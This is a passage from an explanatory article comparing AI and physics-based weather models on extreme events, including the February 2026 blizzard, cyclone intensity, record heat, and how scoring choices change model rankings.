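In the snowfall example, suppose half the members predict 24 inches and half predict 2. Whichever amount falls, the members are off by 11 inches on average. Two members picked at random (possibly the same one twice) also differ by 11 inches on average, because they differ by 22 inches half the time and agree the other half. The score is 11 − 11/2 = 5.5. If every member predicts 13 inches, the first term is still 11 but the second is zero, so the score is 11. If every member predicts 24 inches, the score is 0 half the time and 22 the other half, which also averages 11. The split ensemble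 has the lowest, and so best, score, and each of its members predicts an amount that could fall.

ECMWF had to adjust the formula because the standard CRPS penalises small ensembles, and it trained its model with only two or four members at a time. A "fair" version corrects for this by replacing *M*² in the second term with *M*(*M* − 1). However, if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the fair score. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS. Random noise inside the network makes the members differ.

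Lang and colleagues compared forecast maps of wind about a mile above the ground at one day and ten days ahead. The version of AIFS trained on squared error had lost fine detail by day ten, while members of the CRPS-trained ensemble showed no visible blurring. Averaging those members into one map would still blur the detail, as it does with a physics-based ensemble.

Google's WeatherNext 2 uses a method called FGN (functional generative network), which also trains on the CRPS. The table compares the training targets with the snow totals that a forum user recorded for the highway corridor between Philadelphia and New York.

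| Model | Training target | Snow in the 00 UTC run of 20 February (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | Mean squared error | 4–6 |
| AIGFS | Mean squared error for GraphCast, the network it is based on; unclear for NOAA's further training | 4–8 |
| AIFS ENS | Almost fair CRPS | – |
| WeatherNext 2 | CRPS | 4–6 |
| IFS | None (physics-based) | 3–6 |

The training target made no visible difference in this run. The WeatherNext 2 figure may be an average over its ensemble members, which would blur it however the model was trained. By the 12 UTC run, the AIGFS forecast had risen to 15–21 inches, so if NOAA kept GraphCast's squared-error target, that target did not prevent a forecast of heavy snow.

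### Cyclones that are too weak

Models trained with the CRPS or a similar method can still make storms too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN and GenCast, an earlier Google ensemble model, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms scored. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But both AI models' peak winds were too weak compared with ECMWF's analyses, while the IFS ensemble's were within 10% of those analyses.

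The training data may be the cause. Cyclone winds in ERA5, which most AI models are trained on, are weaker still. Google trained both models further on ECMWF's sharper analyses, yet Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' predicted intensities stayed close to ERA5's. A model trained on storms that are too weak can therefore produce sharp maps and still predict storms that are too weak.

Other studies have found the same problem with hurricanes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, identifies intensity as a weakness of AI models. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched the GFS on the track but, unlike the GFS, underestimated the winds near the ground. According to the review, rankings on intensity can also reverse when researchers check forecasts against hurricane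 records instead of ERA5.

The evidence is more mixed for storms outside the tropics, including nor'easters. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* (Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which AI models systematically made such cyclones too shallow. The 2026 paper covers storms Ciara, Dennis and Jorge, which hit the United Kingdom in February 2020. In ten-day forecasts, the average error in pressure over the country was 3.2 hPa for GraphCast, 4.7 hPa for Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather, and 5.9 hPa for the average of the IFS ensemble. The AI models made Jorge too weak at its peak, but the IFS average tended to make all three storms too weak.

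That comparison favours the AI models, because averaging an ensemble weakens the storms in a forecast in the same way that squared-error training does. The best single IFS member had an error of 4.5 hPa, but the researchers could identify it only after the storms. GraphCast and the IFS average performed almost equally well on wind.

No published comparison for the February 2026 blizzard gives the central pressures that AIFS and AIGFS predicted. Forecast snow totals are a poor substitute, because a low total for New York could come from a weak storm or from a strong one too far out to sea.

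### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Press accounts such as Yale Environment 360's suggested that AI models had trouble with the blizzard because it had little precedent. Researchers call a physically possible event stronger than any on record a "gray swan", and they have good evidence that AI models have trouble with such events.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above. This cut the data by a quarter, so they also trained a control version with all the strong storms kept but a quarter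 of the samples removed at random. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The control version did about as well as the one trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The failure would have been hard to notice in advance, because all the versions had similar scores for ordinary weather and for hurricane tracks.

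However, a model can learn from strong storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong hurricanes in either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific from the training data, the model still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, though less accurately than the version trained on all the data. The training data also included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help in the same way. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air and have a different wind pattern.

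*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of record rain in Dubai in April 2024, supports this. ERA5 had 60 millimetres of rain around the city in 12 hours, while the training data had never exceeded 33 there. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers then trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. The new version still predicted the right weather pattern but only slightly more than 30 millimetres of rain. The original model had evidently learned about heavy rain from storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. They found no evidence that it could extrapolate from weaker storms.

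These results make rarity an unlikely explanation for the forecasts of the February blizzard. *The intensification of the strongest nor'easters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a storm-tracking program applied to ERA5 found 900 nor'easters with a central pressure of 980 hPa or lower between 1940 and 2025. At a steady rate, about 465 of these would have occurred from 1979 to 2022, the years AIFS was trained on. Some were deeper than the February blizzard, which reached 966 hPa. A storm in March 1993 reached 961.3 hPa, and one in January 2018 reached 952.8 hPa.

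The amount of water that fell was not unprecedented either. Radar estimates reached about 2.25 inches (57 millimetres) over 24 hours in the snowiest areas. According to Sun and colleagues, GraphCast's training data included a storm of the same general type with 126 millimetres in 12 hours. The snowfall set a local record in Providence, though the storm ranked only ninth in Central Park. Even for Providence, a global model could have learned from heavier precipitation elsewhere, as GraphCast did for Dubai.

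The errors in the February storm also don't match those in the hurricane experiment. In that experiment, the model trained without strong storms got the track right but the intensity wrong. In February, most models' main error was placing the storm's track too far offshore.

Rarity might still have affected the forecasts of less obvious features, such as how quickly the storm deepened or how several disturbances in the jet stream merged. Nobody has counted how many storms in ERA5 developed in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that the winds of the strongest nor'easters have strengthened since 1940, so the problem could grow.

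### Coarse grids and missing detail

A grid cannot show anything much smaller than its cells. AIFS's cells are about 28 kilometres wide, and a repeating pattern of heavy and light snow needs at least two cells to appear. If a 14-kilometre-wide band covering half a cell gets 30 inches of snow and the other half gets 14, the cell shows the average, 22 inches. The model can therefore have the right average snowfall and still be 8 inches too low in the band and 8 inches too high beside it.

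Neural networks also tend to produce less detail than their grids allow. During training they learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi, a Chinese AI model, had too little fine-scale variation in precipitation even one day ahead, and that FuXi's shortfall grew much worse at longer lead times. FuXi predicted a peak of about 25 millimetres five days before the Dubai storm and 44 millimetres one day before. Both forecasts were for the same storm, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

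The same problem affects storms well within the range of a model's training data. The researchers examined the five wettest storms of this type in their test period, including one that hit Florida in December 2023. ERA5 showed at least 90 millimetres of precipitation in 12 hours for each storm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts showed between 30 and 60, although its training data contained heavier cases.

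Loss of detail near a storm's centre can also break the link between pressure and wind. In a mature hurricane, above the layer of air slowed by the ground, the two roughly satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where *g* is gravity and *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure at distance *r* from the centre. The right side combines the outward effects of the wind *V* circling the storm and of the Earth's rotation, *f*. The two sides match in ERA5, but in FourCastNet's forecasts they did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model was trained on the full data. This result is for hurricanes, which have a different structure from nor'easters.

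An AI model with a coarse grid can sometimes still predict intensity well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model trained on a database of observed cyclones as well as on atmospheric analyses. Its input grid is coarser than those of global physics-based models, but it forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model with a very fine grid. This suggests that better training data can make up for missing detail, at least when predicting a single number such as a hurricane's peak wind, though it would not produce a map of snow bands.

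WindBorne provides some direct evidence of missing detail in the February storm. For the presentation *Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons*, Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) ran the company's WeatherMesh-6 starting 48 to 60 hours before the storm deepened fastest. The average of its 50 members had the timing and peak intensity about right, but its low was slightly too weak and too far southeast during the fastest deepening. MPAS, a physics-based model, better matched the storm's turn to the northwest in that period but then weakened the storm too quickly. They also mention an "inherent failure" of global AI models to show fine precipitation structures.

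The difference between the two models may come partly from averaging, since the researchers compared an AI ensemble's average with a single physics-based forecast. Burg and colleagues found that this storm was weaker and deepened more slowly in ERA5 than in the Weather Prediction Center's charts, so even an AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have made the storm too weak.

These errors are small compared with the ones that mattered for New York. Missing snow bands could explain why a model failed to distinguish Newark's snowfall from LaGuardia's, but not why AIFS predicted far too little snow for the whole New York area on Friday, or why the IFS, with much smaller grid cells, predicted even less.

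### Errors in the starting analysis

Errors in the starting analysis affect AI and physics-based models alike. If an error in a storm's position doubled every two days, a 20-kilometre error would grow to 160 kilometres after six days, enough to move the heaviest forecast snow off the big cities.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how much small changes to a forecast's starting conditions can matter. They used a weather model to calculate which small changes would make Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, more like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the United States in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a track like Sandy's and became more than 20 hPa deeper. Because they searched for the most effective changes, ordinary errors in the starting conditions would usually have much less effect.

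Burg and colleagues tested how missing observations affected forecasts of the February storm. They reran their WeatherMesh-6 forecasts three times, leaving out in turn WindBorne's balloons, ordinary weather balloons and one type of satellite data. In the ensemble average, the storm's position moved by no more than 10 to 20 kilometres and its pressure by no more than 0.15 hPa, although its position in individual members moved by up to 70 kilometres. Leaving out ordinary weather balloons generally had the largest effect. When the team left WindBorne's data out of MPAS, the forecast changed more than the AI average did.

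These tests began on Friday afternoon, so they cannot explain the larger errors from Tuesday to Thursday, when there were fewer observations of the disturbances that later formed the storm. Leaving out one kind of observation also does not show errors that remain when a model has all of them.

The starting analysis is still the best explanation for Friday morning's forecasts, which split by forecasting centre. It fits Tuesday's forecasts less well, because AIFS and the IFS disagreed even though they start from the same analysis.

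### The IFS missed the storm too

AIFS forecast the storm better than the IFS, a physics-based model that started from the same analysis, both as an ensemble four days before the storm and as a single forecast on Friday morning. If squared-error training, the rarity of such storms or a coarse grid had decided the outcome, AIFS should have done worse.

AIFS might have beaten the IFS by more without these weaknesses. But the IFS made the same kind of error for reasons unrelated to training, so a poor AIFS forecast alone is not evidence of an AI weakness.

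NOAA's models are better evidence of a problem specific to AI. Early on Thursday, the GFS predicted a major snowstorm for southern New England, while AIGFS kept most of the snow offshore. AIGFS did not match the GFS forecast for New York until Friday morning. Both models start from NOAA's analysis, so the difference must come from the models themselves. AIGFS may have blurred the storm, or it may have predicted a sharp storm too far out to sea, as the physics-based UK model did that day.

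Pressure maps from Thursday's AIGFS runs could help distinguish blurring from an ordinary track error. A broad, shallow low would point to blurring, and a deep low in the wrong place would point to a track error. For AIFS, researchers could compare the single forecast with individual members of the CRPS-trained ensemble. If the single forecast's low was consistently shallower than the members' lows at the same lead time, squared-error training would be a likely cause.

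## What large-scale tests show about AI models and extreme weather

Studies that score thousands of extreme events disagree about whether AI or physics-based models forecast them better, largely because researchers score the forecasts differently. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, predicts record heat, cold and wind more often than single-forecast AI models do. It therefore misses fewer records but raises more false alarms, so the ranking depends on which error a score penalises more. In one comparison, two AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble did. Hardly any of this research covers snow.

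### Two studies with opposite results

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the IFS beat every AI model they tested on record heat, cold and wind. Two years earlier, Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, had found a slight advantage for AI on the most extreme 5% of temperatures and winds. Both studies used the single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. Both also measured the root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error) only on occasions when an extreme occurred. Their other choices differed:

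| | Zhang and colleagues | Olivetti and Messori |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather |
| Period | 2018 and 2020 | 1 January to 16 December 2020 |
| Area | Land outside the Antarctic | The whole globe, also split by region |
| Definition of an extreme | Beyond any value for that place and calendar month in 1979–2017 | Among the most extreme 5% of values in the area |
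| Grid spacing | 0.25° (about 28 km) | 1.5° (about 167 km) |
| Reference data in the main test | ERA5 for AI models, ECMWF's own analysis for the IFS | ERA5 for all models |

For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record covers one grid cell at one hour, so a single heatwave can produce many records. Even so, heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's land values, and cold records about one in 5,400.

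Across all 2020 weather, most of the AI models had smaller errors than the IFS. For record-breaking weather, the IFS had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest value in the training data. This is the pattern we would expect if the rarity explanation is correct.

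Olivetti and Messori found that GraphCast had significantly smaller errors than the IFS worldwide on hot, cold and windy extremes at most lead times. Pangu-Weather performed about as well as the IFS, doing better on heat one to three days ahead and worse on heat and wind at longer lead times. In North America, however, the IFS beat both AI models on hot extremes.

Differences between the events may explain part of the conflict. Values in the top 5% are about 55 times as common as the heat records, so the AI models' training data included many like them. A record also has to be unusual for its place and month, whereas Olivetti and Messori pooled all the values in an area before taking the top 5%, so an ordinary summer afternoon in a desert could count as extreme heat.

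### Why scoring only real disasters rewards false alarms

Scoring a model only when an extreme occurred sounds reasonable, but it ignores every false alarm. Suppose there are five blizzards in 100 winter days, and three models forecast them:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct on the 5 blizzard days | Correct on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a blizzard | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100% | 5% |
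| Skilful model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 97% |
| Never predicts a blizzard | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 95% |

A model that always predicts a blizzard ranks first in a test that scores only blizzard days, although its forecasts are useless. Scoring every day instead favors a model that never predicts a blizzard, because it is right 95% of the time.

The same problem affects forecasts of amounts. If a city has a 10% chance of 24 inches of snow and a 90% chance of 2 inches, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 4.2 inches. But if only the big storms count towards the score, forecasting 24 inches every time scores best. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster has to choose between an honest forecast and a good score.

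Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran two checks. In one, they scored only cases where both the IFS and GraphCast had predicted a record, and the IFS still had smaller errors. However, this check leaves out false alarms from only one model.

The other check is stronger evidence. The researchers made each model's forecasts more or less extreme by varying amounts, then counted hits and false alarms. When both models caught the same share of records, a smaller share of the IFS's alarms were false. The adjustment allows for a model that is consistently too mild, so the dilemma alone can't explain the result. But the main version of the check scored GraphCast against ERA5 and the IFS against its own analysis, and those two datasets disagree about where many of the records were.

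### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how far such choices decide the result. One of them, Zhongwei Zhang, was also the lead author of the study that favoured the IFS. They list seven choices that anyone comparing the models has to make:

- Which forecasting systems to compare. An AI model trained on squared error aims at the average outcome, while a single physics-based run shows one possible outcome. Ensembles and newer versions may rank differently.
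- Which data to treat as the truth. ERA5 favours AI models trained on it, and ECMWF's analyses slightly favour the IFS. Weather stations are more independent but cover the world unevenly.
- Which grid to use. Averaging forecasts onto a coarse common grid removes detail, and a model with a fine grid has more detail to lose.
- Which variables to score. A model can be good at temperature and poor at wind, and a value at one moment is a different target from a daily maximum or total.
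- Which places and times to include. GraphCast beat the IFS on heat worldwide in 2020 but lost to it in North America.
- What counts as an extreme. It could be a record, the top few per cent of values or anything above a fixed limit.
- How to score the forecasts.

The researchers then used the same set-up with a different score. They compared the IFS with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, using 708 runs from 2022 and lead times of one to ten days. All four models started from ECMWF's analyses, which the researchers also used to check the forecasts. They kept the earlier study's definition of a record.

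One of their scores was the squared error on real records only, as in the earlier study. Another was a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. For a forecast *x*, an outcome *y* and a high threshold *t*, it is

(*y* − *t*)₊² − (*x* − *t*)₊² − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *t*)₊,

where the small plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the old record is 35°C, the two scores treat the same mistakes very differently:

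| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error on real records only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, but too cool | 37°C | 39°C | 4 | 4 |
| Miss | 33°C | 37°C | 16 | 4 |
| False alarm | 37°C | 33°C | Not counted | 12 |

The first score ignores the false alarm, and the second penalises it three times as much as an equally large miss.

On real records only, the IFS generally did best for heat, cold and wind, which reproduced the earlier result. Under the threshold-weighted error, the IFS did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Under a third score, which recalibrates the forecasts first, neither kind of model was consistently better.

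Counts of hits and false alarms explain the reversal. Across all lead times combined, the table shows the share of real records each model missed and the share of its predicted records that did not happen.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
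| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, the IFS predicted about 1,520, of which 531 were correct and about 990 were false alarms. Aurora predicted 380, of which 268 were correct and about 112 were false alarms.

Which forecast is more useful depends on the cost of preparing, *C*, and the loss it prevents, *L*. The IFS caught 263 more heat records than Aurora but raised 1,141 more alarms in total, so it is the better guide when

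1,141 × *C* < 263 × *L*, or *C*/*L* < 0.23.

A city should therefore use the IFS if preparing costs less than about a quarter of the loss, and Aurora if it costs more. Messori and colleagues cite a study that found a similar trade-off for temperature and wind, with the IFS worth more where protection was cheap and AIFS worth more where it was expensive.

Biegert and colleagues also separated the information in each forecast from its calibration, meaning how well its values match the outcomes that tend to follow. Forecasts from all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Most of the difference in the threshold-weighted scores came from calibration, which worsened sharply for the IFS at longer lead times.

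The first of the two squared-error scores rewards exaggerated forecasts, and the second favours models trained on squared error. The February blizzard doesn't fit the general pattern, since the IFS predicted less snow for New York than AIFS did on the Friday before the storm.

### Comparing models after recalibration

A model that always underestimates severity can still be useful. If it predicts 6 inches of snow whenever 12 fall, and 12 inches whenever 24 fall, anyone who knows this can double its forecasts. A model that predicts 24 inches at random half the time can't be corrected so easily. An ordinary error score combines these two faults, and recalibration separates them.

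In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the IFS before comparing them. For each place, they replaced a model's single forecast with a range of outcomes and their probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not produce a lower range. They then scored the probabilities with a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond a chosen threshold. This score still penalizes a model for giving probability to an extreme that does not occur, so exaggerating the chance of extremes does not improve its score overall.

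The test used 702 runs from 2020 on a 1.5° grid, with ERA5 as the ground truth. It covered temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and 24-hour precipitation, at thresholds from ordinary values to records. GraphCast beat the IFS on monthly records for every variable and lead time. These included record low pressure, the study's closest measure of an unusually deep storm. For record precipitation, GraphCast's advantage was largest at short lead times.

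The researchers also counted how often each model was best at predicting values above the historical 99th percentile, across all places, variables and lead times. FuXi was best in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and the IFS in 19.3%.

These results probably overstate the AI advantage in the first few days. In the main test, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 and were also scored against it. The researchers got broadly similar results when they checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analyses. But when the October study applied the same kind of score to models that all started from those analyses, the IFS led at short lead times. The two studies also used different years, grids and AI models, so the reference data may not be the only reason their results differ.

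Another weakness is that the researchers fitted the recalibration to the same forecasts they scored. Places with any record precipitation had fewer than two such records on average, so the method could adjust to the events in the test. The researchers repeated the analysis for Pangu-Weather and the IFS with a correction fitted to 2018 and 2019. The ranking mostly held for the top 1% of values, but the correction generally fell further short of its potential as events became rarer.

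This limits how much recalibration could have helped in February. A forecaster recalibrating the AIFS prediction of about 8.5 inches for New York would have needed to know how much snow usually followed such a forecast there. Few such forecasts would have been followed by 20 inches of snow.

### AI ensembles and record heat

Comparing ensembles avoids much of this difficulty because both kinds of model produce the same kind of forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. It uses forecasts from 2022 of near-ground temperature over land, up to five days ahead. It defines a record in nearly the same way as Zhang and colleagues, but separately for each hour of the day, and uses ECMWF's analyses as the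 main reference.

Their main score for whether a record occurred was the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the record falls and 0.49 if it stands, so lower is better. The table also shows how often a record was hotter than every member of an ensemble.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
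|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Weather services often correct an ensemble for known errors before they use it, and correcting the IFS ensemble removed most of its complete misses. Many of the IFS's failures therefore came from forecasting a range of outcomes that was too cool or too narrow. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The number that occurred was only 72% of the number it forecast, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles still clearly outperformed the corrected IFS.

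Wessel and colleagues argue that this weakens the earlier case against AI. The single IFS forecast was warmer than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of record cases, so its error on those records was much smaller. Both forecasts come from the same physics-based system, so the difference in error comes mainly from averaging. A single AI forecast trained on squared error has the same disadvantage as the ensemble average.

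The choice of reference data strongly affected which events counted as records. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's analyses contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two datasets therefore differed on roughly half or more of the events the models were supposed to predict. The effect can be larger for wind. When Zhang and colleagues switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's analyses, the number of wind records for 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235.

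The rankings also changed when ERA5 was used as the truth. The IFS ensemble then had a better Brier score for record heat than both AI ensembles three days ahead, but not twelve hours later, when it was daytime over most of the world's land. The AI ensembles were trained on ECMWF's finer analyses, and many of the records they predicted appeared only in those analyses.

The AI models outperformed the IFS when checked against weather stations, which provide a more independent test. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, while WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records completely, and the IFS ensemble missed just over 60%.

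This is good evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but it covers one year and one variable. The IFS ensemble has since moved to a finer grid. Success with heat also may not carry over to a blizzard, because temperature varies far more smoothly from place to place than snowfall does.

### Extreme precipitation

Zhang and colleagues left precipitation out because ERA5's estimates have large regional biases. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) instead used American rain gauges to compare GraphCast with the HRRR, NOAA's physics-based model with a 3-kilometre grid. The version of GraphCast tested starts from NOAA's analysis and is closely related to AIGFS, so the study is more relevant to the February blizzard than most.

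The test used 973 runs from January 2022 to August 2024 and evaluated forecasts of six-hour precipitation up to two days ahead. Loveday and Hertneky defined extreme precipitation as amounts above each station's 99th percentile. They again scored the forecasts with a CRPS that ignores differences below the threshold but still penalizes false alarms.

A fine-grid model can predict a realistic band of heavy rain a few miles from where it falls and suffer the double penalty for misplaced weather. To reduce this effect, the researchers gathered all the forecast values in an area around each gauge and treated them as equally likely outcomes. The size of the area changed the result:

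| Area around the gauge | HRRR values | GraphCast values | Better score for extreme precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell from each model | 1 | 1 | GraphCast at every lead time |
| About 21 by 27 km | 63 | 1 | HRRR, but only at short lead times |
| About 63 by 81 km | 567 | 9 | HRRR, but only at short lead times |

For precipitation of all amounts, the HRRR was better at every lead time when the areas matched. For even rarer events, above the 99.9th percentile, its only statistically significant advantage was at six hours with the larger area. The HRRR takes in radar data, which may help it in the first few hours, but Loveday and Hertneky did not test this.

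GraphCast also predicted heavy amounts much less often than the gauges recorded them, while the HRRR matched the gauges closely. Part of the gap arises because a gauge measures a single point, while GraphCast predicts an average over a large grid cell. But averaging the HRRR over a similar area reproduced only a small part of the gap, so the smoothness of GraphCast's forecasts must account for much of the rest. After a simple recalibration, the HRRR was better than GraphCast at distinguishing extreme cases from others in six-hour forecasts. In forecasts of 24 hours or more, GraphCast did slightly better when the researchers used the larger area, but the difference was not statistically significant.

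A user who wants the right rainfall amount at one gauge could therefore prefer a different model from a forecaster who wants to know whether a county faces heavy rain. Neither result helps much with the main dispute in February, which was about forecasts three to six days ahead, because the HRRR runs in this test stopped at 48 hours.

For longer lead times, Messori and colleagues cite a comparison of AIFS and the IFS over China. AIFS had smaller overall errors in precipitation forecasts one to five days ahead, but which model did better on extreme amounts depended on the score used.

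### The overall picture and the lack of research on snow

In their review, Messori and colleagues conclude that AI models mostly do better than physics-based models on temperature extremes and on the position of large weather systems. The evidence on heavy precipitation is mixed. They conclude that physics-based models do better on intensity and on record-breaking events, although only a handful of the papers they reviewed cover record-breaking events.

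That last conclusion depends heavily on the study by Zhang and colleagues and on individual cases. The review excluded preprints and does not cover the recalibration study or the comparison of ensembles on record heat. With both included, the evidence suggests that single AI forecasts tend to understate records, but that AI ensembles have beaten the IFS ensemble on record heat. It is still unclear whether they can do the same for record wind or precipitation.

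The global tests also use the IFS as the physics-based standard, usually because it is widely regarded as the best. In February the GFS did much better than the IFS, so global tests comparing AI models with the IFS can't show whether forecasters should trust the GFS when it disagrees with an AI model.

None of the multi-event tests of records or heavy precipitation described above scored snowfall. The review mentions two papers on snow in the northeastern United States, but both used machine learning to improve the output of a regional physics-based model, so neither tested an AI model on its own. Other papers covered winter precipitation types in China, such as freezing rain.

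The research most relevant to the February storm is a Penn State project. Greybush and Spallone (2025), in *Implications of AI for Atmospheric Predictability of Convection and Winter Storms*, set out to compare AI and physics-based models on winter storms in eastern North America, including how realistically each showed a storm's structure. According to Messori and colleagues, the resulting 2026 paper found that AI models had errors up to 20–30% smaller for high-impact storms on the East Coast and captured the main streams of air within the storms seven to ten days ahead.

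This favours AI for the kind of storm that hit in February, but it doesn't settle whether AI predicts snow better. The improvement is 20–30% at most, and a smooth forecast can have a smaller error over a whole region and still predict too little snow for New York.

A better test would score snowfall forecasts over many winters and include big storms that a model predicted but that never came. Few storms are available for such a test. Chen and colleagues counted an average of about ten strong nor'easters a year, and many of those dropped their heaviest snow elsewhere or out at sea. AIFS can be tested fairly only on storms since 2022, when its training data end.

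## How the same models did on other storms

AI models had a clearer advantage in the hurricanes of 2025 and 2026 than in the February blizzard, at least in forecasting storms' paths. There is much less evidence from other snowstorms. ECMWF has described one record snowfall that AIFS predicted earlier than the IFS, but reviews of the huge winter storm that crossed the United States in January 2026 scored weather companies and agencies rather than individual models. The AI models mostly did better on routine scores from the same winter, though those scores measure temperature and pressure patterns more often than snow.

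### Gulf Coast snow, January 2025

From 20 to 22 January 2025, a winter storm broke snowfall records along the US Gulf Coast, where snow is rare. Moldovan and colleagues used it as a test case for AIFS, comparing forecasts made 10, 8, 6 and 4 days ahead. Their paper calls it Storm Éowyn, but that name belongs to a different storm that hit Ireland and Britain that week. AIFS predicted the snow ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. Both models forecast it correctly four days ahead.

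The researchers write that the storm had no clear analogue in AIFS's training data. If so, the forecast is evidence that AI models can predict storms with little precedent. But the snowfall was unusual mainly for its location. The training data include much heavier snow farther north, and AIFS may have learned from that, as GraphCast seems to have learned from heavy rain elsewhere when it forecast the Dubai storm.

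ECMWF, which developed AIFS, also chose the case and did not report how often the model predicted Gulf Coast snow that never came. The researchers checked the forecasts against short-range IFS forecasts instead of measured snow depths. The AIFS maps must come from a later rerun, because the version in use in January 2025 did not predict snowfall. The rerun is still a fair test, since the model's training data end in 2022, but no forecaster had those maps ten days before the storm.

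The same paper also examines a slow-moving storm in Queensland, Australia, that dropped nearly 1,700 millimetres of rain in a week at one gauge in early 2025. Two days ahead, AIFS and the IFS both predicted more than 300 millimetres in 24 hours in some areas. AIFS also fairly consistently predicted very heavy rain near the wettest area up to five days ahead. Although AIFS tends to smooth its forecasts, it can evidently still predict very large totals.

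### The winter storm of 23–26 January 2026

A month before the blizzard, a storm brought snow, ice and bitter cold to more than 40 states. The heaviest snow, 12 to 18 inches or more in many places, fell in a band from eastern Missouri through Pennsylvania to Massachusetts, according to ForecastWatch's *Major U.S. Snowstorm Forecast Accuracy Analysis January 23-26* (2026). Early model forecasts put the band farther south, from Oklahoma and Arkansas through Kentucky and Tennessee to Virginia. The models shifted the band north as the storm approached.

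ForecastWatch, a company that checks the accuracy of weather forecasts, collected snow maps from seven providers on 22 January, about a day before the storm began in the central United States and two days before it reached the Midwest. Some of the largest errors were in the forecasts for Kentucky. The Weather Channel predicted more than 18 inches for the northern half of the state, and OpenSnow predicted two feet or more across much of it. Most of Kentucky got less than 5 inches.

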